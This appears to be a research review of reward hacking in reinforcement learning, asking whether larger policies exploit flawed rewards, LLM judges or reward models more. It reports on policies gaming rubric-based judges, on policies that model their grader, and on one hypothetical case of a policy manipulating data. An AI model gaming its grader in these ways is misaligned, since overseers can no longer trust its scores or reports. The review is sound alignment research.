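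A KL penalty on actions worked well in the traffic task, probably because blocking a ramp takes a long series of unlikely choices. Suppose the base policy gives a stopped car a 50% chance of staying put for another second. The probability of waiting a full minute is 1 in 2⁶⁰, so a policy that always waits that long has a KL divergence of about 42 nats from the base policy. The same penalty had almost no effect in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the probabilities of individual actions, but over many doses the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in how often the policy reaches each situation does penalize this drift.

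Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, because only one sequence of words produces any given text. They expect the difference to matter when language models hold long conversations or use tools. The baseline detectors in the 2022 study also compare action probabilities, so they would presumably have trouble detecting the same kind of drift.

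None of this later work settles the effect of policy size when there is a starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which follows the network designs of Laidlaw and colleagues, uses only one size per environment, such as four layers of 512 units for traffic and two layers of 128 for the pandemic. The tasks are still in use, most recently in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026).

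### Whether the problem should grow with capability

Pan and colleagues expected exploitation to become more serious as reinforcement learning gets better algorithms, more data and larger networks. Each of these lets an agent search a wider range of policies, which raises the risk that it fits a flawed objective too closely. Their experiments support this for several flawed rewards and cover a far wider range of policy sizes than the OpenAI experiment.

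The argument doesn't predict how fast the problem should grow, which flaws a larger agent will exploit, or at what size. A phase transition, by its nature, can't be predicted from smaller agents. The argument also leaves open the possibility that greater capability helps. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* has one clear example of this in the pacifist game, and *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding models tend to have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Other research on code models has found a size threshold beyond which exploitation appears, so not all the evidence from language models conflicts with the 2022 result.

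## Why theory allows either answer

Pan and colleagues thought of a policy as a search for high scores, so a more powerful search should find more of a reward's mistakes. Gao and colleagues instead suggested that their gaps were nearly equal because training only reweights answers the policy could already give. Size would then matter only through the answers the policy starts with.

### A stronger search for flaws

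In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues compared flaws in a reward to software bugs, which become much more likely as a program becomes more complex. They likewise expected exploits to become more likely as an agent and its available strategies become more complex. A learned reward is also vulnerable because it scores text or images that vary in a huge number of ways, and a policy can exploit an abnormally high score along just one of them. A fixed reward also can't respond as the policy changes during training. The paper suggests replacing it with an agent that looks for high-scoring behavior a person would reject, but this agent would have to be more powerful than the policy it checks.

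*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes a related argument. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising the included attributes eventually means lowering the others.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The gold reward is the sum of all four, the proxy reward is the sum of the first two, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The values below are invented to fit these rules, with the added assumption that no attribute can be negative.

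| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, but it then does harm as diversity and well-being fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. These conditions require that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and, roughly, that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the gold reward stays above a given level.

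This theorem assumes that the agent eventually reaches the highest possible proxy reward, so two policies that both get there do equally badly in the table. A stronger policy does worse only if the weaker one stops earlier. The theorem also holds the resource limit fixed, although a more capable system might do more with the same resources. If the squares could add up to 144, the highest proxy reward would come with a gold reward of 17, slightly higher than at the start.

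Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that competence itself creates the danger. A humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something terrible. For a fully capable agent to be safe, they show, the proxy reward must contain at least this much information about what its designer wants:

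(1/p) · D bits.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach on average. D measures how much better the agent's results must be than those of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If p is one in a million and D is 2 bits, the proxy needs at least 2 million bits. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues think the requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes.

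The proof assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, but reward models are useful because they generalize from the comparisons they were trained on. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous.

They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than one with no information, even with a very uninformative proxy. However, they model limited capability as a penalty on KL distance from a harmless starting policy, so a larger network that stays equally close to its starting policy doesn't count as more capable. Their result therefore supports the claim that moving further from the starting policy is dangerous, but not the claim that larger policies move further.

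### Policies that model their grader

The arguments so far do not require the policy to know anything about how its grader works. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart's law. One of them, adversarial Goodhart, covers cases where someone deliberately games a measure. A language model would do this if it worked out what its grader rewards and wrote its answers accordingly. It could then directly use an exploit that trial and error would rarely find.

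*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar argument about situational awareness, a policy's knowledge of its own circumstances, including how people train and test it. Closer human scrutiny might catch most misbehavior by a policy that lacks this knowledge, but would work less well on one that has it. More complex outputs also give a policy more ways to exploit its reward. For example, a policy rewarded for novel scientific findings might manipulate its data to produce them.

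*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) proposes a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" to explain why exploitation gets worse "as models get smarter". A reward compresses many human concerns into a single score, so answers as different as a valid proof and a fabricated one may both receive full marks. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues expect policies to exploit surface features such as length at first, then to start modeling the grader as they become more capable than it is.

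The hypothesis comes from a survey of other research, not from an experiment that varied policy size. Wang and colleagues cite Beacon, a test of twelve models in which more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. They attribute this to larger models being better at inferring what users believe. But Beacon compared finished models, not policies optimized against the same reward model.

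If exploitation depends on a policy's ability to model its grader, the policy's capability relative to the grader should predict exploitation better than its size alone. Two policies too weak to model the grader might show equal gaps, while a third that can model it might show a much larger gap.

### Training as Bayesian updating

The case for little effect starts from the usual objective in RLHF, which rewards high scores and penalizes KL distance:

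objective = average of r(y) over answers y from π − β · KL(π, π₀).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy for this objective is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

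The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version that keeps β throughout. The KL distance is an average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the objective is the average, over answers from π, of

r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

After substituting this for r(y), the π₀ terms cancel and leave

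objective = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every π. KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. The starting policy, π₀, is the prior, and the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 0.5, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. This factor is the same for policies of any size, so size affects the result only through π₀.

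Gao and colleagues' two starting policies would have had the same π₀, and therefore the same π\*, if both had imitated the human-written answers perfectly. Greater size would only have brought a policy closer to perfect imitation, which is consistent with the 6B policy's better start.

With best-of-n, policy size can matter only through π₀, because the policy's parameters never change. For reinforcement learning, the same conclusion also requires assuming that training comes close to π\*.

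As the formula's penalty weight β approaches zero, π\* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Every policy that initially gives this answer some probability would therefore finish with the same gold reward, regardless of the policy's size.

### Where training departs from the ideal

At any KL distance, no policy has a higher average proxy reward than π\*. Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty can't have reached π\*, because adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues still applied the Bayesian account, because the penalty affected the gold reward in a similar way to early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence with Bayesian inference holds as training converges. The equivalence is therefore a rough guide to the gold reward in these runs, and a poorer one to the proxy reward.

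Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the chosen target. If a larger network can represent π\* more accurately, or gets closer to it in the same number of steps, size will matter for reasons the formula leaves out. The larger network could exploit the reward model more or achieve more real improvement, depending on what the weaker policy was missing.

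Limited exploration also makes training depart from the formula. The formula raises the probability of every high-scoring answer, but reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only the answers that the policy samples. Suppose the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10 million answers. A run that samples a million answers has about a 10% chance of containing the exploit. If a larger policy produces it once in 100,000 answers, a run of the same length would contain it about ten times, and training can begin to reinforce it.

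Capability can also narrow exploration. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned simple grid-based safety tests into text tasks for language models. Even before further training, the models achieved high observed reward but did badly on a hidden safety measure. Reinforcement learning widened this gap because the models were already competent enough to settle on rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. Some apparently safe behavior came from misunderstanding the task, so a weaker model may exploit a reward less only because it has not understood how to earn it.

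### How spread in quality changes the gap

The earlier case of a gold reward G with independent, normally distributed error E also shows how much the starting policy π₀ alone can change the results. Let σ_G and σ_E be the standard deviations of G and E over the starting policy's answers. The proxy reward P = G + E has standard deviation σ_P = √(σ_G² + σ_E²).

Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(P/β) raises its mean by σ_P²/β and leaves its spread the same. The KL distance is the square of that rise divided by 2σ_P², so the rise in proxy reward equals σ_P · √(2KL). As before, gold reward and error share this rise in proportion to their variances:

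gold gain = (σ_G²/σ_P) · √(2KL)

proxy–gold gap = (σ_E²/σ_P) · √(2KL).

At a KL distance of 2 nats, √(2KL) is 2. In the table, policy A is the weaker one, and B, C and D are possible stronger policies whose answers vary less in real quality than A's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of gold reward, σ_G | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spread of error, σ_E | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| Rise in proxy reward | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
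| Gold gain | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

Policy B has less than half of A's gold gain and a larger gap, though it searches no harder. Its answers differ less from one another in real quality, so error accounts for more of the difference in their scores. If the errors also vary a little less, as in C, the gap is the same as A's and only the gold gain is smaller, which is what Gao and colleagues reported. If the errors vary much less, as in D, the gap is smaller than A's.

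The comparison changes again if the policies train with the same β instead of moving the same distance. The gap is then σ_E²/β, which doesn't depend on σ_G. With the β that takes A to 2 nats, B has the same gap as A, 1.41, but a gold gain of only 0.51 and a KL distance of 1.36 nats. The 6B policy in the 2022 experiment had likewise moved less than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps, but that experiment used no KL penalty, so the match is only suggestive.

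This model may also explain why proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in earlier RLHF experiments, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian account did not yet explain. In the model, proxy reward rises exactly in proportion to √KL when scores are normally distributed and training reaches π\*.

### Why gold reward can fall

In ideal KL-penalized training, errors that are independent of gold reward never make gold reward fall, whether or not they are normally distributed, as long as Z is finite. The factor exp((G + E)/β) equals exp(G/β) · exp(E/β), so independent errors don't affect how strongly training favors answers with high gold rewards.

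Best-of-n can behave differently because it picks the answer with the highest proxy reward, which is the gold reward plus an error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes errors that are independent of gold reward and follow a power law, so very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If extreme errors are more common than extreme gold rewards, proxy and gold reward are negatively correlated among the top scores, because an answer at the top probably scored so high because of a large error. As n grows, gold reward can rise and then fall back towards its starting average, but independent errors can't push it below that average.

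Gold reward can fall further if the answers that the reward model overrates most are also bad ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related problem, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization goes outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. In the milder regressional Goodhart, the proxy is merely imperfect, as when basketball players are chosen by height alone. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

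Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly, and their gold rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But it gives a score of 6 to a rare kind of answer whose gold reward is −1. The table applies the formula for π\* to two starting policies that differ only in how often they produce this exploit.

| Exploits among the starting answers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
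|---|---|---|
| Highest gold reward reached | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| KL distance at the peak | 0.72 nats | 0.30 nats |
| Exploits among the answers at the peak | 10% | 12% |
| Gold reward when β = 2/3 | −0.31 | −0.91 |

The policy with more exploits peaks lower and much earlier, although both policies follow the same ideal rule. The Bayesian account therefore allows policy size to have a large effect. The effect depends on whether a larger policy starts with more exploits or fewer. Its better imitation of careful human writers should make strange, high-scoring answers rarer, but its broader knowledge could make persuasive false answers more common.

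### Why one reward model teaches at different speeds

A fixed reward model can also train one policy quickly and another slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, a measure of how much the scores differ among answers that the policy is likely to give. If nearly all of those answers get the same score, training has little to tell it which ones to favor. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

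(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to both gold and proxy reward, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks answers.

Razin and colleagues also construct two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the answer the first model scores highly learns quickly from that model, but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The reverse is true for another policy. Both policies start with the same average gold reward, so the difference in speed doesn't come from one policy being better at the start.

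The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, with scores put on the same scale. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones. With longer training, however, the gold reward under an imperfect proxy leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

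In further experiments with policies of up to 3 billion parameters, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy. One gave every policy the highest reward variance and the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the policies trained with it did not gain the most gold reward. High reward variance can therefore speed up exploitation as well as improvement.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers, so it can make more errors on one policy's answers than on another's. One reward model, trained only on answers from models other than the policy, correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that data but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, correctly ranked 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's.

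A stronger policy may have low reward variance and learn slowly if its answers are all similarly good, but it can have high variance and learn quickly if the reward model separates its answers clearly. The theorem doesn't determine which of two sizes learns faster, because the bound also depends on properties of the network that can change with size. Razin and colleagues proved the result about different policies for a simplified case in which each answer has its own adjustable parameter and training uses exact gradients.

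### What each argument predicts

These arguments predict different patterns when two policies train against the same reward model.

| Argument | Proxy–gold gap of the stronger policy | Other expected observations |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger search | Larger | The weaker policy finds similar exploits if it trains for longer |
| Modeling the grader | Much larger once the policy can model the grader | Exploits are specific to the grader, and a more capable grader delays them |
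| Bayesian updating from similar starting answers | About the same | Gold reward peaks at about the same KL distance |
| Bayesian updating from different starting answers | Larger, smaller or the same | Samples taken before training already show the difference |
| Different reward variance | No fixed direction | Gold reward peaks at different training steps, and the difference shrinks when plotted against KL distance |

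Running best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the same policies and reward model would help separate these explanations. If the stronger policy has a larger gap with both methods, the cause is probably in the answers it gave before training. If the larger gap appears only with reinforcement learning, the cause is more likely what the policy learns or how training explores. The test can miss rare exploits, though. With 60,000 samples per question, best-of-n will usually not find one that appears once in a million answers, but reinforcement learning may still reach it by first making similar answers more common.

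## Medical answers graded by a weak judge, with policies from 7B to 32B

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made a cleaner comparison than the 2022 one by giving every policy the same grader. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with the language model GPT-4o-mini judging all the answers. Larger policies wrote better answers according to a stronger panel of judges, but the share of new credit that GPT-4o-mini gave by mistake rose about equally at all three sizes.

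### Rubrics as rewards

Most medical questions have no single correct answer that a program can check. The judge instead works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, such as "lists at least three symptoms". It marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question in a sample of 500. The policy sees only the question, so it has to learn what the rubrics reward from its scores.

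The policies came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Mahmoud and colleagues trained them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, 16 in this case, and compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the judge wrongly credits a criterion in all 16 answers, the mistake cancels out, but if it does so in only some of them, training reinforces whatever those answers have in common.

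All three runs used the same training questions, learning rate and small KL penalty. The researchers wanted to check that the exploitation they had found with the 7B policy also occurred with larger policies.

### The exploitation rate

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded each policy's answers to 300 evaluation questions, using the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge. Its combined grade, the panel reward, served as the gold reward.

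The exploitation rate covers only the criteria that GPT-4o-mini has started crediting since the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). It is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. The invented example below is about an answer on a sprained ankle.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at the last checkpoint | Judge now | Panel models that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
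| Recommends rest and elevation | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Names three signs that call for a doctor | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why to avoid heat at first | 3 | Not met | Met | 2 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The judge had already credited the last criterion, so it doesn't count. The other three have a total weight of 12, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 7/12, or 58%.

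The exploitation rate is the proportion of newly credited weight that the judge credits by mistake, so it can rise even when the amount of wrongly credited weight falls. For example, if the judge newly credits a total weight of 100 early in training, 39 of it by mistake, and later newly credits 40, 26 of it by mistake, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Two policies with the same exploitation rate can therefore have different proxy–gold gaps.

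Some of the mistakes are also unrelated to optimization. GPT-4o-mini credited 10.3% of all medical criteria against the panel's majority when grading answers from the untrained 7B policy, and it failed to credit another 6.8% that the majority accepted. If the panel accepted about 29% of criteria, roughly the untrained policy's score elsewhere in the paper, then GPT-4o-mini credited about 32.5%, and nearly a third of those credits were mistakes.

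### Results at three sizes

| | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate at the first checkpoint | about 39% | about 39% | about 39% |
| Rise during training | about 25 points | about 25 points | about 25 points |
| Step with the highest panel reward | 250 | 200 | 400 |
| Last training step | 475 | 450 | 400 |

By the end, the panel considered nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight a mistake. Much of the initial 39% probably reflects the judge's existing inaccuracy, so the 25-point rise is better evidence of the effect of training.

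All three policies reached similar training rewards, but the larger ones reached higher panel rewards. The two scores were therefore closer for the larger policies at the end of training. The larger policies may also have started with higher panel rewards, so this doesn't show that they had a smaller proxy–gold gap.

The steps at which panel reward peaked show no clean trend. The 14B policy peaked before the 7B one, and the 32B policy's highest panel reward came at its last checkpoint. Its panel reward might have kept rising with more training, so step 400 is only the earliest point at which it could have peaked. (Mahmoud and colleagues also write that training reward peaked much later than panel reward at all three sizes, which can't be true of the 32B policy if its run ended at step 400.)

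The panel reward curves were also too flat to locate the peaks precisely. For the 7B policy, one table in the paper lists a slightly higher panel reward at step 350 (0.3792) than at step 250 (0.3789). For the 32B policy, stopping at step 325 instead of 400 would have lowered the panel reward by at most 0.13 percentage points.

Step 325 comes from a second measure, which needs no judge. The researchers showed each policy the rubric, had it write answers, and compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. This measure had a correlation of at least 0.96 with panel reward at every size, and by it the best steps to stop at were 250, 200 and 325. It supports the shape of the panel reward curves but also shows no trend with size.

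The 7B policy's panel reward leveled off during reinforcement learning, even though the policy could already write much better answers by the panel's standards. Before training, its panel reward was 0.25 without the rubric in its prompt and 0.75 with it. Training on the judge's scores never raised its reward without the rubric above 0.38.

The judge's mistakes may explain why size made little difference. GPT-4o-mini often marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer covered only some of them, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A 7B model can easily write answers that benefit from these mistakes, so the larger policies may have had no advantage in exploiting them.

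### Comparison with the 2022 result

The pattern resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy performed better without exploiting its reward model more. The new experiment also removes one doubt about theirs, because the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, certainly graded every policy. But it doesn't cover a wider range of sizes, since its largest policy is about 4.6 times the size of its smallest, compared with five times in the 2022 experiment.

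The study also tested only one subject, medicine, with one weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy once, because they lacked the computing power to repeat runs. Their confidence intervals show how much the results might vary with a different set of 300 questions, but not with another training run of the same policy.

The unequal run lengths make the comparison even less clear. If both rises were exactly 25 points, the 400-step run would have risen almost a fifth faster per step than the 475-step run. But the researchers give the rise only approximately, so it can't establish that the 32B policy learned to exploit the judge faster. The number of training steps also doesn't show whether the policies had moved equally far from their starting points.

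In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained smaller policies, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical and science questions. They also used GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Both judges graded the policies on benchmarks whose questions were not in the training data.

The table shows their ordinary training runs. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and all scores are percentages.

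| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best gold score | 19.8 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Medicine: late gold score | 16.3 | 23.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine: late score from the training judge | 66.3 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| Medicine: difference between the late scores | 50.0 | 46.9 | 40.3 |
| Science: best gold score | 50.3 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
| Science: late gold score | 34.4 | 41.6 | 50.4 |
| Science: late score from the training judge | 82.5 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
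| Science: difference between the late scores | 48.1 | 46.6 | 37.2 |

In both subjects, the larger policies had higher gold scores and a smaller difference between the two judges' scores. The training judge's scores varied much less with size, as they did at Scale AI. Some of the difference may again have existed before training.

The drop from the best gold score to the late one measures overoptimization more closely. In medicine it was 3.5 points for the 1.7B policy, 4.7 for the 4B and 3.0 for the 8B. In science it was 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points. The 4B policy's score dropped most in both subjects, so these runs don't show overoptimization steadily increasing or decreasing with size.

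Chance could account for differences this small. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B policy on medicine twice with a modified reward that left out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step. The two runs had the same settings, but their late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point gap is larger than any difference between policy sizes in how far the medical gold score fell. Similar variation between runs could also move the peaks in the Scale AI experiment.

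### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a grader's scores on the "met" and "not met" labels. Each label's score accounts for both false alarms and misses. A macro-F1 of 100 means perfect agreement.

The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The panel's unanimous rejections, on which the exploitation rate depends, scored 80.5 against the experts' "not met" labels. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

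Experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for professional questions, reports a macro-F1 of 81.3 between two experts. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports 57 to 73 between physicians, depending on the theme. These figures are only a rough guide because the questions and rubrics differ, but the panel seems to agree with experts about as well as one could expect.

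The researchers argue that their exploitation rates are therefore a lower bound on what humans would find, but I'm not convinced. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion does give a lower rate than a majority vote would. However, the experts could still agree with GPT-4o-mini against the whole panel, especially since it scored only about four points below the panel models.

The experts also graded answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by policies trained to satisfy a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a case in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger gold judge. If the 32B policy fooled the panel more often than the 7B one did, their true exploitation rates would differ even though the measured rates are equal.

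Even a panel that applied the rubrics perfectly would miss some of the decline in answer quality, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something and less than 9% depends on avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with a 7B policy trained against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%, finding the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate and much wordier. The comparison of policy sizes relied on rubric scores, so it can't show whether larger policies declined more or less in this way.

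Judge quality had a clearer effect than policy size. The exploitation rate showed no comparable rise when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. With that judge, the 7B policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 by step 450, whereas with GPT-4o-mini it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277.

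## Story writing judged by generative reward models, with policies from 0.6B to 8B

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Unlike the medical experiments, theirs showed a trend in when policies of different sizes peaked, but only with one of the two kinds of judge they tested. With a judge that reasoned before choosing between two stories, the two largest policies peaked in gold reward earlier than the two smallest, and the 8B policy peaked first. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 4B and 8B policies were still close to their best when the recorded runs ended.

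### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text instead of a number. In this study, each model judged stories by reading a writing prompt and two stories, then outputting "A" or "B". The answer-only judges wrote the verdict immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first.

The preferences came from Reddit, where people post stories in response to prompts and vote on them. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected pairs of stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Raychev and colleagues trained Alibaba's 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. That is probably close to the highest agreement possible on this data, since Fein and colleagues' own trained reward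 models reached 78%.

The gold evaluator then labeled more pairs of Reddit stories, and the researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold verdicts directly. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the medical experiments, which rewarded them for reaching the gold verdict, whatever their reasoning. On held-out Reddit stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. The comparison of policy sizes used only judges with 4 billion parameters.

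### Online DPO

A judge that only picks a winner gives no score for PPO to maximize. The researchers instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons. DPO starts from the earlier formula that links the reward to π\*, the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the policy π being trained takes the place of π\*, every story has an implied reward: β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) plus a term that is the same for all stories written for one prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two such stories. Putting that difference into the usual loss for reward models gives

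loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ),

where y⁺ is the story the judge preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and π₀ is a frozen reference policy. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred story more probable relative to the rejected one. A small β lets the policy move further from π₀.

Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new stories for the judge to compare, so the judge increasingly receives text unlike the Reddit stories it was trained on. At each step, the policy here wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the trainer dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts.

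### Elo ratings

Every ten steps, the researchers saved a snapshot of the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared stories from different snapshots, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A snapshot with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means 85%.

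Ratings are comparable only when they come from the same set of contestants and the same evaluator. For example, with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, the peak gold rating is 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another. The training judge's ratings are on a separate scale from the gold evaluator's, so subtracting one from the other does not give a proxy–gold gap.

### Two patterns with the same size of judge

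The table shows the results with 4B judges. The two ratings marked "about" are the answer-only rating minus the reported difference.

| Policy | Peak gold rating, answer-only judge | Peak gold rating, reasoning judge | Difference (95% interval) | Peak step, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,013 | 1,048 | −35 (−134 to 49) | near the end |
| 1.7B | not listed | not listed | 113 (43 to 176) | near the end |
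| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,353 | 135 (49 to 241) | about 320 |
| 8B | 1,736 | about 1,434 | 302 (158 to 573) | about 130 |

The runs lasted about 460 steps. With answer-only judges, the 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450. The choice of judge mattered little for the smallest policy but a lot for the 8B policy. The 8B policy's best stories under the answer-only judge would beat its best under the reasoning judge about 85% of the time.

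Raychev and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of model size. The fitted gold rating rose with each doubling of policy size, by 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges, which correspond to win rates of 73% and 66%. The fit has six coefficients for 16 runs, so it is a weak basis for predicting other runs.

The fitted gains are also weak evidence about exploitation. They use the average of each run's five best snapshots, so they don't reflect how early the rating peaked or how far it fell afterwards. They include any advantage the larger policies had before training, which may account for part of the 176 points.

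### The evidence that larger policies exploit sooner

The runs with the reasoning judge are the most direct evidence so far that stronger policies exploit a reward sooner. The same kind and size of judge graded policies of four sizes, all trained with the same method. At 192 prompts per step, the 8B policy peaked after about 25,000 prompts and the 4B policy after about 61,000, while the two smallest policies were still near their best after about 88,000. Neither the 2022 experiment nor the medical ones showed this pattern.

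The 4B policy's decline is clearly overoptimization. From step 320 to step 460, its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. According to these ratings, the training judge would prefer the later stories 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier ones 85% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues nevertheless suggest only that larger policies "may exploit a rewarder's weaknesses sooner". They say the curves don't identify a mechanism or prove that a larger policy is harmful in itself.

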